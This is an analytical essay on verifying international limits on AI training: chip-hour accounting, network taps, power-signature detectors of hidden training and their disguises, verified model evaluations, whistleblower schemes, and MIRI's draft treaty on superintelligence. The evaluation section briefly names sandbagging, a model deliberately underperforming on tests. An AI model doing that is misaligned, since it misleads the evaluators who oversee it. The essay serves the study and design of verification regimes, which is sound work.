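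*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable" but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. At 18 visits a year, one team would need between 19 and 74 years to visit every data centre above 10 megawatts once. An AI inspectorate would have to be far larger than nuclear inspectorates have been, or do most of its monitoring with equipment left on site.

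Inspectors can count a site's chips on a visit, which is enough to enforce a cap on the size of data centres. To show what the chips have been used for, the operator has to account for their time.

At a large site, even a small gap in the accounts can hide the training of a serious model. Suppose a site has 20,000 chips, which provide 43.2 million chip-hours over 90 days. If inspectors can verify the use of 95% of these, 2.16 million remain unverified. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, those hours are enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the estimate given earlier for DeepSeek-V3.

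### Accounting for the chips' time

Baker and colleagues' three hardware layers are different ways of closing that gap. One uses security features inside the chips, which could log what each chip has done. This would give inspectors the clearest view, but they would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chips. China and the United States each have little reason to trust logs kept by chips designed in the other country. Older chips without these features might also need replacing.

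Another layer consists of network taps, devices that copy data from the cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a tap that neither side would have to trust. It would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world and compute a cryptographic hash of all data entering or leaving. The inspector would receive only the hashes, and an optical splitter on the line would let the operator confirm this. The operator would keep the original data. Later, the inspector could pick any hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, which would check it without showing it to the inspector.

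The tap would make it hard to get a finished model out of the building without leaving a record, provided that physical monitoring ruled out any other route, such as a hidden cable. It would not stop a forbidden training run inside the building. Nobody has built the device, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

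The secure facility could also re-run a small sample of the declared work and compare the results. According to Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of exposing an operator who has misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there are. But AI computations do not always give exactly the same result twice, so inspectors have to tolerate small differences, and an operator might exploit that tolerance. Both governments must also trust the facility, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

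Re-running can also leave unpublished research hidden. A secure facility can confirm that a company used the 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP it declared without revealing that a secret method let each operation achieve as much as five would otherwise. Companies would be unlikely to accept the check without this protection, but the parties would need to know about such methods to set the right threshold.

Scher and Thiergart prefer a simpler way of limiting training. Inspectors would let groups of, say, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but give each group a very slow connection to everything else. The connection would be fast enough to send text to customers but too slow for the constant exchange of updates that large training runs require. Inspectors could check the cables without seeing any code. The limit would become less effective if developers learned to train with less communication,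 which Harack and colleagues also include among their pessimistic assumptions.

### Recognising training from outside

Baker and colleagues' remaining hardware layer has sensors that measure physical quantities such as power. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify workloads from power use if a state was trying to deceive the inspectors. Researchers have since tested such classification several times, with better results than that judgement suggests.

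*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether training can be detected from readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip and built a classifier that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy. They then devised 20 families of disguise and tested the classifier on each family without first showing it any examples. It caught more than 90% of the disguised training in 15 families but only 43% in the hardest. The operator's own software collects the chip readings, so the method also needs tamper-proof hardware to stop the operator from faking them.

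An external sensor avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 chip and recorded 17 open-weight models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and other computing with 97% accuracy. It detected three kinds of disguised training at least 99% of the time, even when the disguise was absent from its training data. It detected a fourth kind only 48% to 88% of the time, but adding a rule that identifies when training updates the model's parameters raised this to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

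Both classifiers learned from examples of forbidden work, so an operator may evade them with a disguise that nobody anticipated. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, trained a detector only on permitted work and had it flag everything else. In a day of recordings from one H200 GPU, the detector flagged all 188 episodes of training hidden among legitimate work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

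This detector relies on recordings that contain only permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording, the detector can learn to treat training as permitted and will then raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the detector with a known training run, but Kimpson found that it sometimes still detected openly run training after it had stopped detecting hidden training.

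These checks become harder with many chips. If every chip in a 10,000-chip data centre set off a false alarm once every 8.8 hours, inspectors would receive about 27,000 false alarms a day. They could ignore isolated alarms and investigate only when thousands of chips raised alarms at the same time, since a large training run synchronises its chips. Nobody has yet tested this at a real site of that size.

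Measuring the whole building's power use may be easier. In large training runs, the chips compute together and then exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for tracking this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. The most effective disguise hid up to 73% of the five-minute samples, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87% of such runs, with false alarms on 0.1% of innocent ones. All the data were simulated, and other equipment with a similar rhythm would also cause false alarms.

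In small experiments, a developer using this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to train an equally good model. Secret algorithmic progress can offset that extra compute. Even at the top of the range, a company with an unpublished method that was five times more efficient could hide its training and still use less compute than a competitor training openly with public methods.

### Confirming that an evaluation is authentic

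Unlike these checks, a verified evaluation would measure what a model can do. It is the only hardware-based check that would show the effect of an unpublished method, because a better method produces a model with higher scores.

Scher and Thiergart break the problem into three parts. The evaluator must have the right model, neither side may steal the other's secrets, and the test must measure something useful. Hardware can help with the first two. Some chips have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that runs only approved code and can prove to outsiders what it ran. The developer would load an encrypted model into it and the evaluator would load encrypted questions. Both would receive a score and a hash of the model. If the model in the developer's data centres later had the same hash, the evaluator would know that the developer had not submitted a weaker model for the test.

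Any change to a model changes its hash, so a company that often updates its internal model would need frequent re-evaluations, or an agreement on which updates are too small to require one.

Existing chips may not be secure enough to keep out a well-resourced government, and even perfect security would not make the tests themselves reliable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both of the study's authors work, says in its *Summary* of the study that in 2026 AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", when a model does worse in a test than it could, among the unsolved problems. An evaluation also covers only the models that a company submits, so inspectors still have to check the chips to be sure that there are no others.

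### How soon, and with how much access

The main studies disagree less about readiness than they appear to. Harack and colleagues say that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think many agreements could be verifiable very soon, although most of the methods they describe need years of research. The studies differ mostly in how much access they assume inspectors will have. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, so inspectors can make up for missing technology by examining sites in person. Harack and colleagues assume that states will want to keep their most sensitive computing private, so the privacy-protecting technology has to exist first.

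The refusals of inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe favour the more cautious assumption.

Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get round all three hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress, but think methods that rely on people could provide some assurance sooner. Wasil and colleagues call one-sided methods such as satellites a valuable starting point because governments have long experience with them, but think inspections give firmer reassurance.

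Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about declared sites. They think a combination of inspectors, cameras and sensors is already technically sufficient, because inspectors who are still in doubt can have the power cut off. That would stop a forbidden run, but it would also interrupt computing services for every hospital and bank that used the same data centre. Governments would object to such a shutdown on legal, commercial and sovereignty grounds, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

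According to IFP, none of the main verification technologies is mature in 2026, and "by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people" work on them worldwide. The published tests are consistent with a field this small and immature. Gargiulo and Kulp and, separately, Kimpson ran their tests on H200 chips hosted by the same company, Amodo Design. Progress is slow partly because the equipment is expensive. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million.

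IFP proposes shared test equipment, prizes and a pilot data centre in which every computation could be verified. It also suggests a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win money for cheating undetected or for catching other teams that cheat. The contest would address the largest gap in the evidence, since researchers have so far mostly tested their detection methods on disguises they invented themselves. IFP concedes that foreign governments may have less confidence in tools that the US government helped to develop. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, believe that verification could widen the scope for cooperation between the two countries, and look for lessons in the countries' past cooperation.

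IFP warns that without better tools, a promise to "pace" AI development could turn into a promise to stop it, because it is much easier to verify that a data centre is switched off than that it is doing only permitted work.

### What a hidden data centre could train

The limit on satellite detection makes it possible to estimate how much training could escape notice. The example below uses these assumptions:

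- An agreement bans training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. One of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare has this limit, and the others that set one range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷.
- With published methods, the capability that worries the parties takes 10²⁶ FLOP, so the ban leaves a tenfold margin.
- Other governments find every undeclared site with the power of 10,000 H100 chips or more, and none that is smaller.
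- The violator has a single hidden site just under that size, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second without a break.
- The training run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.
- The violator obtained the chips in spite of the chip accounting. It needs about 1% of the million or so that may be unaccounted for today.
- Better methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

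Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run gives 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The violator can therefore use about three times the compute limit without being detected. With published methods, however, this is less than a third of the compute needed for the dangerous capability, so the margin is wide enough to keep the violator from reaching it.

If the violator has an unpublished method that is five times more efficient, the capability takes only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the hidden site can reach it in 58 days. The site's chips, cooling and power use are unchanged, and the other governments, which see only published methods, still believe they have a safe margin.

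The next table repeats the calculation for different detection limits. Each percentage is what the hidden site can do in 90 days as a share of what the capability requires.

| Largest site that escapes notice | Training compute in 90 days | With published methods | With a fivefold secret advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3% | 16% |
| 10,000 chips | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 31% | 160% |
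| 100,000 chips | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 310% | 1,600% |

A secret method that gives a fivefold gain would determine whether a state could evade detection in the middle row of the table, which is the best public estimate of what satellites can detect. If governments could find sites of 1,000 chips, a fivefold gain would not be enough to evade them, and a state that could hide 100,000 chips would not need a secret method.

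Published progress has the same effect, but more slowly. If efficiency triples every year, the hidden site could reach the capability with public methods after about 13 months. Lowering the threshold would not help the parties find the site, so they would also have to improve detection. To rule out a violator with the fivefold advantage, they would need to find sites of about 6,400 chips today and 2,100 in a year, well below the size at which cooling equipment reveals a data centre.

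As in the earlier threshold calculations, the assumption about scale probably makes these figures too pessimistic, but the assumptions about time and place are too optimistic. In a year, the same hidden site could perform 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations and reach the capability with today's published methods. Four such sites could do it in 90 days if splitting the work reduced efficiency only slightly. Either way, though, the violator would have to trust more people with the secret or trust the same people for longer.

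## Checking research and people, and responding to a breach

People who know about a hidden data centre may also be the only source of evidence about research that doesn't need one. Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that about two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's study needed fewer than 16 H100 chips, and infers that chip controls alone would block only about a third of such innovation.

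A better method also leaves little trace on the chips that run it. Some of the most useful knowledge exists mainly in the heads of staff, who can take it to another employer or country.

Baker and colleagues point out that large projects need many expert staff, who are harder to hide than an algorithm. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini.

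### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme depend on how hard it is for a large group to keep a secret.

| Layer | What the host state must do | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programme | Let staff meet inspectors privately and leave them unpunished | The state picks loyal staff, tells each of them little and threatens the rest |
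| Interviews | Make the right people available and let them answer | Staff rehearse a story or know too little to contradict it |
| National intelligence | Nothing | Counterintelligence works, or the evidence is too secret to show anyone else |

Whistleblowers need a safe way to talk to inspectors, and encrypted messages are little help if the state has tampered with their computers or is filming their desks. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that the state regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same length of time, so nobody would stand out by staying longer. In case the state sent impostors, inspectors could check the visitors against publication records and test whether they knew their supposed jobs.

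An employee can expose a violation without knowing there is one. The company would load its declarations, such as its training code and its allocation of computing power, onto a computer in a supervised room. The employee would read the parts about their own work and tell the inspectors if anything was wrong. Representatives of both sides would watch the room but not the screen, so the inspectors would not see the code and the company would not see what the employee was checking. The useful witnesses to a false declaration are mostly researchers and managers, while builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants could also help expose a hidden data centre.

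Financial rewards can also encourage whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, and pays them 10% to 30% of the fines collected as a result of their tips. To discourage false accusations, inspectors could pay only for reports they had confirmed independently.

All this works better against a company than against a state determined to keep a secret. Suppose each of the 287 people on a project the size of GPT-4 has a 1% chance of reporting a violation, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one reports it is 94%. If the state cuts the project to 30 vetted people who each have a 0.1% chance of reporting, the chance falls to 3%. Even the 94% is optimistic, because if fear silences one employee, it will probably silence the others. The Soviet germ-weapons programme employed thousands of people, and Vladimir Pasechnik did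 not defect until 1989. Baker and colleagues accept that it is unclear whether rewards and asylum would overcome a state's serious effort to keep its staff loyal and ignorant.

Interviews can catch people who don't want to reveal anything, because a large group has difficulty keeping a false story consistent. Reliable lie detectors would make interviews much more effective. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, a list of research ideas for a proposed deal between the United States and China, includes lie detectors among the technologies to accelerate, though it acknowledges their downsides. Baker and colleagues decline to recommend lie detectors because governments could abuse them.

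Intelligence agencies don't need the other state's permission to investigate, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them, but their findings are harder for third countries to check. Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China wanting to expose each other's violations.

People also make the hardware checks harder to defeat. Someone with experience of chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people at the manufacturer would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it needs several approvals and leaves a paper trail. But AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, so a secret project will need fewer researchers. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations. A state could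 remove that training, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

MIRI has proposed an agreement that combines controls on chips with controls on research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out its full text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They think superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could lead to human extinction. They want to halt work towards it, potentially for decades, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

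A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections. Above it would sit an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. The council would act only by consensus, and either member could veto the technical body's decisions. The draft has these rules for training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; only techniques on an approved list |
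| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, would have broken the main limit. Developers would in effect have to stop building new frontier models, although people could keep using existing ones. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴.

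The research rules cover work that "would materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or would undermine verification. Four kinds of research are named:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the compute it needs;
- ways of spreading training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute limits;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
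- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. An earlier version, *Article VIII* on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was much broader. It restricted any improvement to frontier methods that raised capability or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

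The technical body would classify restricted work as either controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under monitoring, and their government would have to make that work available to the technical body. Governments would have to prevent prohibited work and could not "assist, encourage, or share" it, which rules out funding, teaching or publishing it. The text has no rule on publishing controlled work. A researcher who made a restricted finding by accident would report it to the technical body through a secure national channel.

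To check compliance, the technical body could track where researchers work, arrange for American and Chinese officials to interview them, and place auditors from both countries inside high-risk organisations. In MIRI's example, OpenAI has given up research and only sells products based on existing models. A few American and Chinese auditors would work there to confirm that it was doing nothing else, much as each American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors.

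Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to frontier work. MIRI's very rough guess is that without the best 500, frontier algorithms would improve at about a third of the present rate. Tracking 500 people is feasible, but they would have to be the right 500, and a secret project could train replacements.

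The draft protects whistleblowers well on paper. It voids their confidentiality agreements, bans retaliation against them and their families, and obliges the parties to offer them asylum. But it lets a researcher's home state oversee the interviews. That may reassure governments worried about espionage, but a researcher with something to report is unlikely to say it in front of an official from their own government. The private visits Baker and colleagues describe would be a better model.

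If one party suspects another of a breach, it first asks for an explanation. The other party has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it. The council can then order a challenge inspection, and the host must open the site within 24 hours. Each country can receive up to 20 of these inspections a year. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes.

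The order of severity is sensible, but the voting rules undermine it. The United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory. A party could take Protective Actions without the council's approval if it had "credible evidence" of work towards superintelligence, and the council would review the action only afterwards. The draft does not define "credible evidence". A government whose request for an inspection had failed might therefore conclude that force was its only option, even though the draft calls force a last resort. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases its inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council votes against it. A council of two could get a similar result by giving each member a yearly quota of inspections that the other could not refuse.

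### Objections to restricting research

Freedom to study and publish is valuable in itself, and most AI research has nothing to do with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that limits on chips won't last without such restrictions. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to five chips after one year and to less than one after three. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which the proposal's supporters also consider wrong. An advance as large as the transformer could also come with little warning.

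They also cite precedents. Since 1946, American law has treated certain information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even outside government. The courts have not settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to describe the hydrogen bomb. The comparison with AI is limited because few people needed to know how to build a hydrogen bomb, whereas companies, hospitals and universities all use AI training methods.

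The boundary between permitted and prohibited research is a more immediate problem. MIRI says it has no good operational definition of restricted research and has not settled on a way to verify the restrictions. To apply terms such as "materially" and "dramatically", researchers would have to predict how important their results will be. A team looking for a cheaper way to train a medical model may find one that works for every model. The list of approved techniques avoids this problem for medium-sized training runs, since inspectors would only have to check whether the code used anything not on the list. But about two-thirds of the innovations in Barnett's study needed less than 10²² FLOP for their experiments, so their inventors could have worked below the level at which the list applies.

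Another objection is that the agreement would give governments new powers to watch researchers and control computers. Scher and colleagues concede that authoritarians could misuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow powers and multilateral control. Their argument may persuade people who share their forecast, but others could fear both outcomes. Multilateral control would also be limited, because the council could amend the agreement without the other members' consent. A country that objected could leave, but only after giving 12 months' notice and surrendering or disabling its large groups of AI chips.

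The last objection is that states would cheat. MIRI expects some chips to escape monitoring and guesses that their combined computing power would equal that of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s. It hopes that this would be too little to be a major concern and expects the number of chips to shrink as they wear out. But by the previous section's arithmetic, 10,000 H100s in one place could perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is 31 times the draft's limit. MIRI's reply therefore depends heavily on deterrence. It imagines leaders so frightened of superintelligence that they would demand whatever access they needed and threaten to destroy the infrastructure of any country that refused. MIRI calls this "verification at gunpoint", and the threats would be less credible if the leaders were less frightened.

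A long halt would also leave inspectors with little idea of what a secret project could achieve. MIRI discusses a supervised "shadow" project, in which an official team would use only as many chips as a violator might have and see how far it got. MIRI takes no firm position on this because the team might build something dangerous.

### Publish, report or prohibit

An agreement could also deal with new findings by making everyone publish them. The AI Futures Project, a research group, proposed this in July 2026 in a scenario called Plan A. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing companies to be more transparent, and spreading power across more companies and countries. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the plan, contrasted it with the present, when AI projects hoard their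 secrets to stay competitive.

Under this "total research transparency", the public could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Model weights and customer data would stay protected.

A July 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence explains how full transparency would help monitors. Outsiders could follow up anything that looked odd, and researchers at rival companies, who know best what to look for, could point out violations. The post's author works at the evaluation group METR and had just led a study of risks at AI companies. In that study, METR had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, so it could not simply ask a company to describe its training process in detail. Lawyers and public relations staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could have information removed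 before publication. For months only a few people at METR could discuss what it had learned.

A duty to publish would also make silence stronger evidence of a covert project. In the earlier example, if the duty cut the share of innocent laboratories that were silent from 10% to 1%, the chance that a silent laboratory had a covert project would rise from 32% to 83%. This assumes that covert projects would not publish harmless work as cover.

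The drawbacks are equally large. The blog's author expects that companies would lose extremely valuable secrets and that the United States would lose much of its lead over China, and thinks a more limited system of outside audits is more likely. A covert project would also receive every new method without doing the research.

With confidential reporting, inspectors would learn about new methods but the public would not. State and European disclosure laws already work this way for some risks. Confidentiality would keep methods from terrorists and smaller rivals, but perhaps not from the main rivals, since the MIRI draft has the technical body pass everything it receives to both Washington and Beijing. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader asked what would happen if the two governments learned of an extremely efficient method that nobody else knew about. Each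 could use it without the other finding out. Reporting only how much compute a method saves could reduce this danger. Inspectors could confirm the figure in a sealed facility, and the method could stay with its inventors.

A ban on certain research would slow the spread of methods at the source. Another reader of the announcement argued that sharing advances should carry criminal penalties, because most progress in AI has come from researchers giving their ideas away. One of the plan's authors replied that such restrictions would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks and the companies' safety claims.

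| Rule | What monitors gain | What rivals and misusers gain | What evidence is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory publication | The current state of the art, many expert eyes, and more suspicious silences | Every new method, but not the weights | Skilful use of a method no longer suggests a secret lead or a leak |
| Confidential reporting | Enough to adjust compute limits | Little, unless reports leak or a government uses them secretly | Outsiders cannot check the reports or learn much from silence |
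| Restricted research | Limits that last longer, and unapproved techniques as a sign of cheating | Nothing new to copy, but a cheat faces fewer competitors | The literature itself, and with it any idea of what a secret project could do |

Confidential reporting would be the easiest to introduce, because companies could report compute savings without revealing trade secrets, and nobody would have to define in advance which ideas are dangerous. But inspectors would see only what companies chose to report, so they would still need whistleblowers and tests of finished models to find out what was missing.

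### How much evidence is enough

Inspectors will usually find an anomaly with several possible explanations, and will rarely catch a violator in the act. Baker and colleagues suggest five responses, from mild to severe: asking for clarification, investigating one site or team more closely, demanding more intrusive access, having chips switched off during an inquiry, and imposing a partial penalty. The partial penalty is meant to deter a state from splitting one large violation into a series of small, ambiguous ones.

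The evidence needed for each response should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If acting against an innocent party does harm *c*, and acting against a guilty one does good *b*, then action is worthwhile when the probability of guilt is above *c* / (*b* + *c*). If questioning a guilty party does 19 times as much good as questioning an innocent one does harm, inspectors should ask whenever the probability is above 5%. If the good done by an inspection is only three times the harm, the threshold is 25%. If sanctions against an innocent country do nine times as much harm as sanctions against a guilty one do good, the threshold is 90%.

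Under the same formula, governments with identical evidence may disagree. If a government thinks a secret project could kill everyone, *b* is enormous, and that government may want to use force on a 1% suspicion. A government that expects the project to bring only a commercial advantage will want near certainty. An agreement should therefore settle the standards of proof before any accusation arises.

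An agreement can also set out who has to prove what. Under the MIRI draft, if the technical body cannot confirm that chips are complying, their owner must switch them off. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate itself a violation, so the other parties could punish the refusal without proving what it was meant to hide.

### A team that stops publishing

Suppose an agreement borrows the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and its deadlines, but allows companies to keep their methods secret. A leading company has a declared site with 20,000 chips. The company's best research team, which used to post a paper every month, publishes nothing for half a year. Inspectors then find that the site's logs account for only 95% of its chip-hours over 90 days. Finally, the company releases a model for which it declared 8 × 10²³ FLOP, but which performs as if it had used five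 times as much.

As calculated earlier for a site of this size, the missing chip-hours would provide about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is almost exactly enough to explain the model. A secret method that is five times more efficient would also explain it. The table shows how the probability of a forbidden project changes with each piece of evidence. The middle columns give the assumed chance of seeing that evidence with and without such a project.

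| Evidence | If there is a forbidden project | If there is not | Probability of a forbidden project | Justified response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any of these signals | | | 3% | Routine checks |
| The team stops publishing | 60% | 30% | 6% | Questions |
| The logs miss 5% of chip-hours | 60% | 10% | 27% | Inspection |
| The model is unexpectedly strong | 60% | 40% | 36% | Inspection |

The silence justifies only questions, because the team may have changed jobs or come under a new company policy. The gap in the logs is the strongest signal, but without the silence it would have raised the probability only to 16%, which justifies questions and closer monitoring but not an inspection.

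The strong model adds less evidence than it seems to, because a team with a valuable new method could innocently both stop publishing and build a better model. The two signals therefore partly overlap. An analyst who treated them as unrelated might put the chance of an innocent team building such a model at 15% instead of 40%, and would then arrive at a probability of 60%. Mertens and colleagues found that efficiency also varies widely between models from the same company.

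The probability is still far below the 90% needed for sanctions, so the inspection matters. Inspectors could look for deleted logs, meet the site's staff privately and use the company's method to train a small model in a secure facility. If the method is five times better and maintenance records explain the missing hours, the probability might fall back to 3%. This assumes that 80% of innocent companies and 4% of guilty ones would pass such an inspection. If inspectors find altered logs and an employee describes the hidden run, the probability might rise to 97%, which would justify sanctions. This assumes that half of guilty companies would be caught this way and that 1% of innocent ones would wrongly appear guilty.

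The company's government might instead veto the inspection. If guilty governments veto 90% of the time and innocent ones, fearing espionage, veto half the time, a veto raises the probability of guilt to 50%. That is far too low to justify sanctions, but the other side could not reasonably ignore it. A rule that punished the veto itself would give the other side a way to respond.

### Changing the limit

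Even if the company turns out to be innocent, its method has made the parties' limit five times too high. To restore the margin, they would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²³ FLOP and reduce the unmonitored group of chips from 16 to about three.

The MIRI draft lets the technical body test models that developers train under its supervision, to learn how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. In an emergency, the head of that body can immediately change the compute limits, the permitted size of unmonitored groups of chips and the boundaries of restricted research. The changes expire after 30 days unless the council approves them.

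Lowering the limit requires approval from both the United States and China. If the method belongs to an American company, the US government could refuse and let the company keep training models that the agreement was meant to prevent. The parties could avoid this by reversing the default, so that an emergency limit stayed in force until both governments agreed to lift it. Every competitor would also learn from a fivefold cut that a method five times more efficient exists.
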